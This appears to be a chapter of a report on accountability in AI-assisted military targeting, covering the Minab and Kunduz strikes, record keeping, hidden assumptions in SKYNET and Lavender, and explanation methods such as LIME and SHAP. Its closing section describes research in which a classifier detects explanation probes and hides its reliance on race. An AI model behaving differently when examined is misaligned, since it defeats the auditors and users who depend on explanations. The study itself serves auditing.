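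The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but accounts differ on which one. Anzalone and Shalev quote a finding of "launching an indiscriminate attack", while EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". US officials insist that their forces would not deliberately target civilians. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

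The US military's findings could settle much of this. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported the start of a formal investigation in March. Members of Congress demanded its findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Representative Jason Crow asked for a publication date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections of 3 November. As of 23 October the Pentagon had published no findings and announced no date, according to EconoTimes. Most of what the public knows about the target record and Maven's role therefore comes from anonymous officials, often at second hand.

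### The Kunduz hospital

Targeting errors of this kind happened before Maven. On 3 October 2015, a US gunship attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The charity had given the US military the hospital's coordinates, and the hospital was on the no-strike list of places that forces must not attack.

The military's investigation, which Central Command released in 2016, found that the crew had taken off in a hurry, without a normal briefing and without the no-strike list in the aircraft's systems. A communications failure then kept them from receiving updates in flight. They were looking for a different building, which the Taliban had seized. When the coordinates led them to an open field, they picked the nearby building that best fit the description. Shortly before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters,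 where staff had the no-strike list but did not notice the match.

Unlike the official database at Minab, which was wrong, the official list at Kunduz was correct, but the aircraft did not have it. An investigator who checked only the list at headquarters would have found no error. To reconstruct a decision like this one, investigators need to know what information the equipment in use held at that moment and whether any files had failed to load.

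### What a record must hold

The table sets out what an armed force would have to keep so that an investigator could reconstruct a recommendation.

| Item | What to keep | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The images, messages and database entries as they stood at the time, with their provenance | To find out whether the error was already in the data |
| Timestamps | The times of collection, processing, recommendation and approval | To establish how old the data were and how long the user had |
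| Model version | The exact model and software, with a stored copy | To rule out the effect of later updates |
| Settings | Thresholds, filters, weights and any random seed, the number that starts a random process | To work out why one site made the list and another did not |
| Prompts | The full text that went into a language model, including instructions the user could not see | To separate the user's request from what the software added |
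| Alternatives | Options that the system ranked lower or screened out | To find out what choice the user had |
| User's changes and approval | Edits, overrides and comments, with the name and role of whoever approved | To separate the person's contribution from the software's |

The inputs have to be saved as copies, because a link to a live database shows whatever the database contains when someone opens it. If someone corrects the Minab entry after the strike and the system keeps no earlier version, the link will show an entry that reads "school", and the recommendation will look inexplicable.

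### Why running the model again may not be enough

When a large model is run again on the same inputs, its output may differ from the first, even if the developers have not retrained it. Keeping the model and its inputs may therefore not be enough to reproduce a recommendation later, although this often works for simple software.

Many language models deliberately choose each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different text. Fixing the random seed helps, but results can still vary because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits and has to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1000 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 1000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. Real computers keep many more digits, but a large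 model performs billions of such steps across many processors, and their order can depend on the hardware and on what else the machine is doing. The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when a score is close to the threshold for the target list.

The record must therefore include the output exactly as the user saw it. Rerunning the model is still useful for testing explanations. An investigator could change the label on the Minab site from "military" to "school", leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the site dropped off the list. If it stayed on the list over many runs, something other than the label must have been enough to put it there.

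### What a complete log leaves out

Suppose a log records that an analyst opened a target file at 14:02, looked at two images and approved the target at 14:03. These entries show that the approval took about a minute, but not whether the analyst studied the images, already knew the site well, or approved the target because a superior wanted more of them. A box for written reasons would help a little, though people in a hurry tend to fill it with stock phrases.

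A log also covers only the system that keeps it. A complete log of Maven's work on 28 February would presumably contain the false label and the recommendation, but not the 2019 note, which was in another tool, or the reasons nobody had updated the database. Investigators have to learn such things by talking to people. The Pentagon's inquiry into Minab included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

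### Classification, contractors and storage

A good record is useless to people who cannot see it. The public learned how often flawed intelligence had led to deaths only after The New York Times obtained the military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. Secrecy also limits users inside the armed forces. A planner without clearance for a source may see only the conclusion drawn from it. The system could still show the planner the source's type, date and reliability grade, and reveal an informant's identity only to investigators with the right clearance.

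Contractors can also make recommendations harder to trace. Companies besides Palantir supply models that run inside Maven. A company may treat its code, old model versions and even logs as trade secrets, or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, after which nobody can run it again. An armed force that wants to be able to investigate has to secure access to all of these in the contract, before anything goes wrong.

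Prompts, scores and approvals take up little storage, but video takes up far more. A feed of 5 megabits per second, a plausible rate for high-definition video, fills about 54 gigabytes a day, so 100 such feeds would produce nearly 2,000 terabytes a year. A large data centre can hold that much, but a ship or a forward post with a weak connection may be unable to store it or send it home. Keeping only the clips that led to a recommendation would save space, but it would discard the footage in which the software found nothing. Investigators need that footage if they suspect that the software missed something, such as a family walking into a building.

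## The assumptions behind a recommendation

To make a recommendation, a system needs both data and assumptions about what the data mean, which goals matter most and how much evidence is enough. Two systems with the same images and intercepted calls can therefore recommend different targets if their assumptions differ, and an investigator who has only the data will not find out why. Transparency of assumptions means that these assumptions are visible.

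### How measurements get their meaning

Software can measure an object's size, location and speed. As Holland Michel explains in the ICRC report, software needs assumptions to infer what the object is or why it is there. Phone records, for example, show exactly how often one phone called another. To infer that the owners belong to the same organisation, a program must assume that frequent calls indicate shared membership and that nobody else uses the phones. Either assumption may be false. Two people may talk every day because they are brothers, and a family may share a phone.

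A system relies on more assumptions as it takes on more tasks. A simple tool reports that a vehicle is moving faster than the traffic around it, and the user judges whether that makes it a threat. A more automated tool may mark the vehicle as hostile because it is being driven unusually, comes from a certain district and appeared shortly after a nearby attack. The developers or the training process must have determined what counts as normal driving, which districts are suspect and how many minutes count as "shortly", but the user may see only a red symbol.

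Human analysts also make assumptions, and they seldom write them down. An officer who distrusts a district may be unable to explain why. If a rule-based program gives vehicles from that district a higher score, anyone with access to its code can read the rule responsible. Such software can therefore be more transparent than the staff work it replaces, but machine learning largely removes this advantage. Holland Michel describes each of the millions of parameters in a trained model as an assumption about what an object's characteristics mean. This is a loose use of "assumption", because a single parameter rarely means anything on its own.

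Five kinds of assumption are common in military systems. A proxy is something measurable used in place of something that is not, so frequent calls may be treated as a sign of membership of a group. An objective weight sets how much one goal counts against another. A threshold is the score at which the system does something, such as adding a name to a list. A base rate is the share of the population that has the property the system is looking for. A prediction of enemy behaviour specifies what the opponent will do next. A simulation might assume that enemy commanders choose tactics that protect their own troops.

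Evidence can show that a proxy, a base rate or a prediction is wrong, but weights and thresholds also depend on what the commander wants to achieve and which mistakes the commander is willing to risk.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose a system compares two plans for an attack. It scores each plan from 0 to 1 on three criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

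| Criterion | Plan A | Plan B | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the enemy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Speed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Civilian safety | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With the first set of weights, the system recommends plan A:

A = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

B = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.73

With the second set, it recommends plan B:

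A = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

B = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.78

Both cases use the same data and formula, and neither result contains a mistake. The first set of weights makes speed more important than civilian safety, and the second does the opposite. A commander who sees "Plan A, 0.80", even with all three scores beside it, cannot tell that weighting civilian safety differently would have ranked plan B first.

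Adding the scores also builds in the assumption that speed and effectiveness can make up for almost any danger to civilians. With the first set of weights, plan A would still win by 0.74 to 0.73 if its score for civilian safety were only 0.1. A designer could prevent this by setting a minimum score for civilian safety. A minimum of 0.5 would rule out plan A whatever the weights.

The scores also hide assumptions. Someone had to decide how many expected deaths correspond to 0.4. The 0.9 for plan A's effect might depend on an enemy unit staying where it is for the next six hours. If the effect would be only 0.2 without the unit there, then with the first set of weights, plan A beats plan B only if the unit is more than 80 per cent likely to stay. Holland Michel describes a related assumption in planning software, that whatever is bad for one side is good for the other. But some outcomes, such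 as a burning oil depot upwind of both armies, are bad for both.

### How a base rate changes the meaning of a flag

Suppose a classifier searches 1,000,000 people for members of an armed group. It flags 90 per cent of the members (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

If 0.1 per cent of the population are members, there are 1,000 of them, and the classifier flags 900. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,000 people, or 9,990. The share of flags that are right is

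900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

If 5 per cent are members, there are 50,000, and the classifier flags 45,000 of them along with 9,500 others. Now the share is

45,000 / (45,000 + 9,500) ≈ 83%

The classifier is equally good in both cases, but in the first a flagged person is almost certainly not a member. The developer's test may not reveal this. If half the people in the test data were members, 99 per cent of the flags would be right, and a confidence figure calibrated on those data would be far too high for a population in which members are rare.

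In a war, nobody knows the base rate exactly, and the number of people flagged is not a reliable estimate of it. In the first case, the classifier flags 10,890 people, almost 11 times the real number of members. An armed force that used this count to estimate the enemy's strength would overestimate both that strength and how many of its flags were right.

### SKYNET and the journalist

NSA's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of slides from June 2012, leaked by the whistleblower Edward Snowden, in which analysts at the US National Security Agency described a search for al-Qaeda couriers. The analysts began with seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM cards that they attributed to known couriers, then searched about 55 million phones in Pakistan for users who behaved similarly.

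The program measured 80 features of how people travelled and used their phones. The Intercept (2015) found examples in another NSA presentation, including frequent changes of SIM card or handset, overnight trips, visits to airports and phones that only received calls. These are proxies for being a courier, and each has innocent explanations.

To test the program, the analysts left out one of the seven pairs at a time, trained the program on the other six and on 100,000 random phones, and checked whether it could find the missing pair. They assumed that the random phones did not belong to targets, which is reasonable if couriers are rare. The choice of comparison group mattered a great deal. An earlier, simpler detector had looked promising, but it did much worse once the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had never left Pakistan and Afghanistan.

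The better program wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of ordinary phones when its threshold was set so that it missed half of the couriers. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", keeping only phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The rate fell to 0.008 per cent. The program therefore learned partly from the analysts' idea of how couriers travel.

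A false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent among 55 million phones amounts to 4,400 false alarms. The slides don't include an estimate of how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, the program would find 500 of them, and about 10 per cent of its flags would be correct. If there were 100, only about 1 per cent would be correct. The 50 per cent miss rate is also very uncertain, because it is based on three or four misses among only seven couriers.

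The analysts could start with the highest scores instead of following up every flag. Of the top 500 phones, 21 were already under surveillance, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one on average. The scores were clearly related to something that interested the agency. But surveillance is only a proxy for guilt, and if any of the 21 were among the training examples, the result is less impressive than it looks.

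Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, received one of the highest scores. The slide about him lists his employer and labels him a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. He denied belonging to either. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) noted that the evidence closely resembled a journalist's ordinary contact with sources. The program may have worked correctly in a narrow sense, because Zaidan's phone probably did behave like a courier's. The fault was in the proxy, since travel and call patterns do not show whether someone is meeting militants to carry their messages or to interview them.

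Zaidan was probably already a suspect before SKYNET scored him. The Intercept inferred from a watch-list number on the slide that the government already had a file on him. The analysts presented his high score as an example of what the program could do. But if the file was also based on his contacts with militants, the score and the file were not independent evidence, and their agreement is little reason to think either was right.

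Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that the data scientist Patrick Ball called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in the training. The small number of known couriers is reason enough to distrust the results. But the headline goes beyond the evidence, because the slides don't connect any score to a strike. The analysts called their results preliminary. Former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but that does not show that anyone used SKYNET's scores in this way.

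### Lavender's scores and thresholds

Israel's Lavender system raises the same questions with more at stake. Intelligence sources quoted by Fortune (2024) said it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, using photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections. They said as many as 37,000 people were on its list at one point.

The Israeli military rejects this description. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and not a list of people whom its forces may attack. It also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one, and said that analysts must check every target independently.

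That denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation that Human Rights Watch (2024) examined. In it, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The presentation is good evidence that such a tool existed, but not of how soldiers used it after October 2023. Both accounts may be partly true, since a database can store scores that another program produced.

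The tool in the presentation used positive-unlabelled learning. Its developers start with people they already regard as members and a much larger unlabelled group of civilians and unidentified members. The program looks for what these presumed members have in common and raises the scores of others who share it. To estimate how often the scores are wrong, the developers need to know how many members the unlabelled group contains. That number depends on the base rate, which nobody can measure directly.

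The choice of known members also matters. According to Fortune's sources, the training data included some civil defence workers, who do rescue work. If the developers labelled them as members, the program would have learned to give high scores to people who behave like rescuers.

A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, gives some idea of the proxies. For a very similar "target machine", Sariel suggested features such as belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. In peacetime, a person who keeps changing addresses might be hiding, but after Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza in October 2023, civilians had to move too. Without adjustment, this proxy would have made much of the population look suspicious.

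Six intelligence officers told +972 and Local Call that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* repeats the figure and adds that officers spent as little as 20 seconds approving a strike, often checking only that the target was a man. The 10 per cent presumably refers to the 37,000 people Lavender listed, which would mean about 3,700 errors. It cannot be the share of all civilians that Lavender flagged, because 10 per cent of a population of about two million would be some 200,000 people.

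Even an accurate error rate applies only to the threshold at which it was measured. Human Rights Watch reports that officers set Lavender's threshold. In a hypothetical case, 20,000 people score above a high threshold, and 10 per cent of them, or 2,000, are not members. Lowering the threshold adds 17,000 people with weaker evidence against them, of whom perhaps 30 per cent, or 5,100, are not members. The longer list then contains 7,100 errors, or 19 per cent. An officer looking at a single name would not see this change unless the screen showed the score, the current threshold and the error rate near that score.

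### Civilian casualty cutoffs

Thresholds also limit the harm a strike may cause to civilians. A casualty cutoff value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer may not approve a strike, or must ask someone more senior. Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024) repeats +972's report of cutoffs of 15 to 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative. According to the original investigation, a copy of which is in the AI Incident Database, the military had authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians for a single commander.

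Later reporting supports the lower figure. The New York Times found that from the start of the war, mid-ranking officers could order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to a Reuters summary on the news site Nukta. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who helped select or vet targets, Country News reports. The Israeli military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October 2023, but said that its forces had followed the law. It had earlier told the Guardian that it assesses expected harm for each target rather than by category. Both accounts can be true if the limit only determined which officers could approve a strike, and those officers still judged each case. But an officer with little time may treat anything below the limit as acceptable.

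Senior officers reportedly chose the limit on civilian deaths, although Dawn's headline attributes the permission to AI. Software can at most compare an estimate with that limit. A display that reads "Expected civilian deaths: 10. Within limit" combines an estimate, which may be right or wrong, with a policy limit of 20, which no calculation can show to be correct. The laws of war require commanders to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage of each attack, so a fixed limit cannot do this for them.

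The estimate needs scrutiny too. According to the Times, the Israeli military used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians. Suppose such a model starts from the 40 people who lived in a building before the war. Phone data suggest that only a quarter of the neighbourhood's residents are still there, so the estimate is 10 people in the building, and the strike is within a limit of 20. But phones also disconnect when people can't charge them. Human Rights Watch makes this objection to an Israeli tool that used phone data to track the evacuation of northern Gaza, because Israel had cut the power lines and Gaza's only power station had stopped working. If 60 per cent had stayed, the building would hold 24 people, and the strike would be over the limit.

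Better data could correct the estimate but would not change the limit. Anyone who reviews such a strike therefore needs to see both numbers separately, and the name of whoever set the limit. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of the European Institute of the Mediterranean, lists a low threshold for identifying targets, a high tolerance for model error and a high tolerance for civilian casualties among the concerns about Israel's systems. People set all three, and could do so without any AI. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, likewise argues that changes in how armed forces reason about targets are part of a broader trend that AI did not create alone.

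### Ways to expose assumptions

The simplest remedy is a register, a list of a system's assumptions that users and reviewers can read. Each entry should name the person responsible for it and include an expiry condition, an event or date after which users must check the assumption before relying on it. The table shows some example entries.

| Kind | Assumption | Review it when |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | People who often change phones are more likely to be members | Fighting or an evacuation order forces residents to move |
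| Weight | Civilian safety counts for 0.2 of a plan's score | A new commander or mission brings different priorities |
| Threshold | A score of 80 puts a name on the list for review | Spot checks find more errors than the commander has accepted |
| Base rate | 5 per cent of the people scored are members | The force uses the system in another area |
| Prediction | The enemy unit will stay in place for six hours | The unit moves, or six hours pass |

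A register works only if people act on it. In June 2015 an airstrike on a car-bomb factory in Hawijah, Iraq, killed 70 civilians. The software that estimated the danger to civilians did not account for secondary explosions, in which the strike sets off explosives stored at the target. The ICRC report quotes a military official who later said that planners knew what the factory made and so should not have assumed the estimate was accurate. An entry reading "Not valid for buildings that contain explosives" might have made them stop. In 2017, 105 civilians died in a similar case in Mosul, but the analysts there did not know that the building might contain explosives, so the same entry would probably not have helped.

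Expiry conditions can fail in the same way, because somebody has to notice that the condition has been met. An enemy who changes tactics will try to hide it, and a population's habits may shift too slowly for anyone to pick a date. Even a clear warning may have no effect, which CNN's sources said was the case with notices about outdated records before the Minab strike. Software could block a recommendation until someone has renewed the expired assumption. That would be harder to ignore than a notice, but it could leave a crew without advice during an attack, so it suits planned strikes better than air defence.

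Sensitivity analysis helps users find the assumptions that deserve their attention. The analyst changes an assumption, runs the calculation again and sees whether the recommendation changes. In the example of the two plans, if the analyst raises the weight of civilian safety and keeps effect and speed in their original ratio of 5 to 3, plan A scores higher until the civilian safety weight reaches about 0.30. Above that, plan B scores higher. The screen could then show "Plan A, unless civilian safety counts for more than 30 per cent". The commander can see from this what the choice depends on, but the analysis doesn't determine what the weight should be.

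The method tests only the assumptions the analyst thinks to vary. If the software did not evaluate a third plan or account for the risk of fire, changing the weights will not reveal the omission. Changing one assumption at a time can also miss cases in which two small changes together reverse the advice. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 assumptions with three possible values each give about 3.5 billion combinations. Analysts can test a random sample instead, but may miss a combination that reverses the advice.

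A rival model provides a second estimate based on different assumptions. For the building in Gaza, a count of people in drone video would have been a useful check on the estimate from phone data, because a power cut does not affect the video count. If the two estimates had differed, the user would have had reason to look more closely.

Agreement is harder to interpret, because both models may share the same wrong assumption. Suppose a second formula for the two plans raises each score to the power of its weight, then multiplies the results instead of adding weighted scores. With the first set of weights, it gives plan A 0.77 and plan B 0.71, the same ranking as before. Both formulas use the same weights, so their agreement does not confirm to the commander that the weights are right. Similarly, two classifiers trained on the same list of suspects would repeat its errors, even if different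 companies had built them.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

All of these methods work best when someone already knows the assumptions. The developers of a machine learning system can record its data, labels and goal in a register, but not the rules that the model derives from them. SKYNET's analysts could list their 80 features, but they settled on a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on each case. The rule "people who travel between Peshawar and Lahore and often change phones are couriers" appears in no single line of the program, although the trees together may have much the same effect.

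Analysts can still look for such a rule from the outside. They can change the number of SIM cards in a real record and see how far the score moves, just as an investigator could test the label on the Minab site. Feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a score, gives similar information. Neither method shows whether switching SIM cards has anything to do with being a courier. To find that out, analysts need evidence about people, such as how often ordinary traders and taxi drivers switch theirs.

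Another approach is to test the model on groups that resemble the target for innocent reasons. For a system like SKYNET, these might include journalists, aid workers and long-distance drivers. They need separate tests because the overall false alarm rate barely changes when the model wrongly flags a small group. If 50 journalists in Pakistan regularly met militants and the model flagged all of them, they would add less than 0.0001 percentage points to the false alarm rate among 55 million phones. A test on those 50 alone would give a false alarm rate of 100 per cent and make the learned assumption obvious, but only if the testers had thought to include journalists.

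## How a model's calculation can be explained

A patient reader could follow any single tree in SKYNET's random forest, but nobody can keep all of them in mind at once. A model's transparency therefore depends partly on its size. Developers can keep a model small enough to read. If they can't, they can add a separate method that explains its outputs, or study what its internal parts do.

### Models that people can read

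Interpretable models usually consist of a few rules, a short decision tree or a score that adds up points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a complete set of rules for predicting whether the police will arrest a defendant again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, this model is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use and that draws on more than 130 factors.

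Another of Rudin's examples estimates the risk of a new arrest within three years by adding points, including one for at least two earlier arrests and one for being between 18 and 24. A 20-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a 73 per cent risk. A judge can redo this sum by hand and see what it omits, such as the seriousness of the current charge. The weighted score that ranked plan A above plan B in the earlier example is the same kind of model.

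These models look handmade, but an algorithm found them in data. It searches for the model with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a list of three rules that is wrong in 33 per cent of cases costs 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. A list of ten rules that is wrong in 30 per cent costs 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so the algorithm prefers the shorter one. Without such a price, a decision tree may grow to 200 conditions where five would do, and then it is readable only in principle. The search is hard, because the number of possible lists is enormous, but the program that found the three rules needed less than a minute. It used theorems that rule out most candidates unseen.

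A neural network consists of simple arithmetic. A typical artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes on the sum if it is positive. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.4 and weights of 2 and −3, the sum is 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6. Anyone can check this, but reading all the weights of a model with 32 billion of them, now a medium size, would take a person about 1,000 years at one per second, and no rule about missiles or barracks would appear along the way. The AI company Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* states that its researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it leads to the behaviour they observe.

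Secrecy can also make a model opaque. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated to understand or if its owner keeps it secret, and thinks COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret. A contract that guarantees access to a model solves the secrecy problem, but it does not make a complicated model understandable.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) drew up a programme on explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. It did so because, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), future autonomous systems will be less effective if they cannot explain their decisions and actions to their users.

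*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides from DARPA's programme (Gunning, 2017), lists questions users should be able to get answers to, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When do you fail?" *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes three lines of research: methods for learning more explainable models, interfaces that present the explanations, and the psychology of what makes an explanation effective. The aim was for users to understand the systems and trust them "appropriately".

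By the end of the programme, DARPA's teams had built and tested many methods, but none suited every kind of model and user. Most of the methods developers now use to explain a single output came from elsewhere.

### Local surrogate models

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, uses a simple model to approximate how a complicated one behaves around a single case. It does not need access to the complicated model's internal workings. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, fits a simple formula to the results, and presents the formula's weights as the explanation.

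In the notation of Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, the software looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the complicated model, x′ is an altered copy of the original case, and π(x′) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, much like the penalty per rule above.

Suppose a network scores a parked lorry 0.8 as a possible rocket launcher. The lorry is under camouflage netting, stands near a base and arrived at night. To keep the arithmetic short, the software uses only the original case and three copies, each with one detail changed.

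| Case | Network's score |
|---|---|
| As observed | 0.8 |
| No netting | 0.2 |
| Not near a base | 0.2 |
| Arrived by day | 0.8 |

The formula that fits these four scores starts at −0.4 and adds 0.6 for netting, 0.6 for the base and nothing for the night. An analyst would learn that the netting and the base mattered and the time of arrival didn't, which is useful. But for a lorry with no netting and no base nearby, the formula gives −0.4, which is an impossible score, while the network might well give 0.2. The network may give a high score only when both signs are present, and a formula that adds a fixed amount for each sign can't represent that.

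The result also depends on how much the software's variations differ from the original case. If it used all eight combinations of the three details and weighted them equally, and the network gave 0.2 to every lorry that lacked one or both signs, the best formula would add only 0.3 for each sign. The stated importance of the netting would be halved, even though the network and the lorry are the same. A user who sees one of these numbers cannot tell that a different setting would have produced the other.

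### Shapley values

SHAP, the other widely used method, borrows a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members. When the "members" are a model's inputs, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, and n is the number of inputs. To calculate v(S), the software gives the inputs in S their actual values, sets the rest to a baseline, and runs the model. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score when input i switches from its baseline to its actual value. The first bracket is a weight that makes every order of switching the inputs count equally. (The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.)

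With the first set of weights, plan A totals 0.80, and a baseline plan that scores 0.6 on every criterion totals 0.60.

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A minus baseline | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the enemy | 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | +0.15 |
| Speed | 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | +0.09 |
| Civilian safety | 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | −0.04 |

The contributions add up to 0.20, the difference between the two totals. They need no averaging, because in a model that only adds, each input makes the same difference whatever the others are. But for the lorry, the order in which the inputs are switched matters. If the baseline is a lorry with neither netting nor a base nearby, switching either sign first adds nothing and switching the other second adds 0.6, so each sign's contribution is the average, 0.3.

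The explanation of plan A is exact, but it doesn't show whether 0.2 is the right weight for civilian safety. The second set of weights would give contributions of +0.12, +0.06 and −0.08, which add up to 0.10, and that explanation would be just as exact. A commander who sees "civilian safety: −0.04" may conclude that the plan is only slightly dangerous to civilians, when the number is small mainly because someone chose a small weight.

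The baseline is also a choice. If the baseline score for civilian safety were 0.3 instead of 0.6, plan A's contribution would be 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.3) = +0.02, and the danger to civilians would appear as a point in the plan's favour. But a well-chosen baseline can make the explanation more useful. Using plan B as the baseline, for example, comes close to answering "Why not something else?" The contributions are then +0.05 for effect, +0.12 for speed and −0.10 for civilian safety, which add up to plan A's lead of 0.07. They show that the software ranks plan A higher mostly because it is faster.

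Exact calculation soon becomes impossible as the number of features grows. SKYNET's 80 features would give 2⁸⁰ combinations, or about a million billion billion. SHAP software therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations. It usually takes its baseline from a set of background cases, which the user of the explanation rarely sees.

### Saliency maps and counterfactuals

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which colours the parts of a picture that most affected the output. In the simplest version, the software takes an image and a label, calculates how much a slight change to each individual pixel would change the score for that label, then displays the results as a heat map.

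A saliency map can reveal that a model relies on an irrelevant feature of an image. Rudin describes a network that read chest X-rays and relied on the word "portable", which identified the type of X-ray machine rather than anything about the patient. She thinks even an imperfect explanation would have exposed this. An engineer could use a saliency map to discover that a missile detector is similarly responding to a stamp in the corner of the image.

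But a map shows where the network responds, not how it uses that part of the image. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog, for which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks nearly the same as the map of the evidence for "transverse flute". If a map highlights the roof of a vehicle, an analyst cannot tell whether the network treated the marking there as a red cross or as a hatch. Rudin adds that demonstrations often conceal this weakness because they show only the map for the correct label.

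A counterfactual explanation takes a case and searches for the smallest change that would reverse the output. Rudin's example is a bank customer who would have qualified for a loan with $1,000 less debt. For plan A, which leads by 0.80 to 0.73, the software could report any of these:

- Plan B would win if plan A's effect on the enemy were 0.75 instead of 0.9.
- Plan B would win if plan A's speed were 0.66 instead of 0.9.
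- Plan B would win if plan A's civilian safety were 0.04 instead of 0.4.

All three counterfactuals are true, but the last is the most informative because it shows that plan A would stay ahead until it was almost as dangerous to civilians as the scale allows. Software that looks for the smallest change would report only the first. Rudin objects that what counts as the smallest change differs from person to person and may depend on facts outside the database. For instance, a commander who has just heard that a bridge is down wants to know about speed. A counterfactual can also require a change that is impossible in practice, such as making a lorry two metres shorter.

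A user who wants to know when the system fails needs test results from many cases. None of these explanations help with that, because each covers only one case.

### Tests of the explanations

Researchers have tested whether explanations change when, and only when, they should. Slack and colleagues cite Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, who altered inputs too slightly to change the classifier's output and found that some explanations changed a great deal. They also cite Dombrowski and colleagues, who could make the saliency map show whatever they wanted by altering images in ways no person could see.

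An explanation is faulty if it hardly depends on the model. A tester can check for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. This erases what the network learned, so a faithful explanation should change substantially. Adebayo and colleagues tried this in 2018 and found that some popular saliency methods produced much the same map as before. These methods mostly highlighted the edges of objects, which look like a sensible explanation whether or not the network has learned anything. More recent tools for studying the inside of language models can have the same problem. On networks with random weights, they have found "features" that common quality scores do not reliably distinguish from those found in trained networks.

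Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could control the explanation. They built classifiers that relied entirely on race or, for one dataset, on sex. One of their datasets held the records of 6,172 defendants with COMPAS scores. LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial cases, which look different enough from real ones that a random forest of 100 trees could learn to spot them. The combined program judged real cases by race but switched to a feature unrelated to race when it detected an artificial case.

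The deception worked slightly better on LIME than on SHAP. LIME ranked the harmless feature first in every test case for the defendants and for a second dataset on crime in US communities, and in 91 per cent of cases for a third dataset on German borrowers. In one example, the weight LIME gave to race went from −0.42 to 0, while the weight it gave to the harmless feature went from 0 to 0.42. SHAP ranked the harmless feature first instead of the real one in 84 per cent of test cases for the defendants, 85 per cent for the borrowers and 100 per cent for the communities. When the program used a combination of two harmless features instead of one, race dropped from first place in only about 70 per cent of cases.

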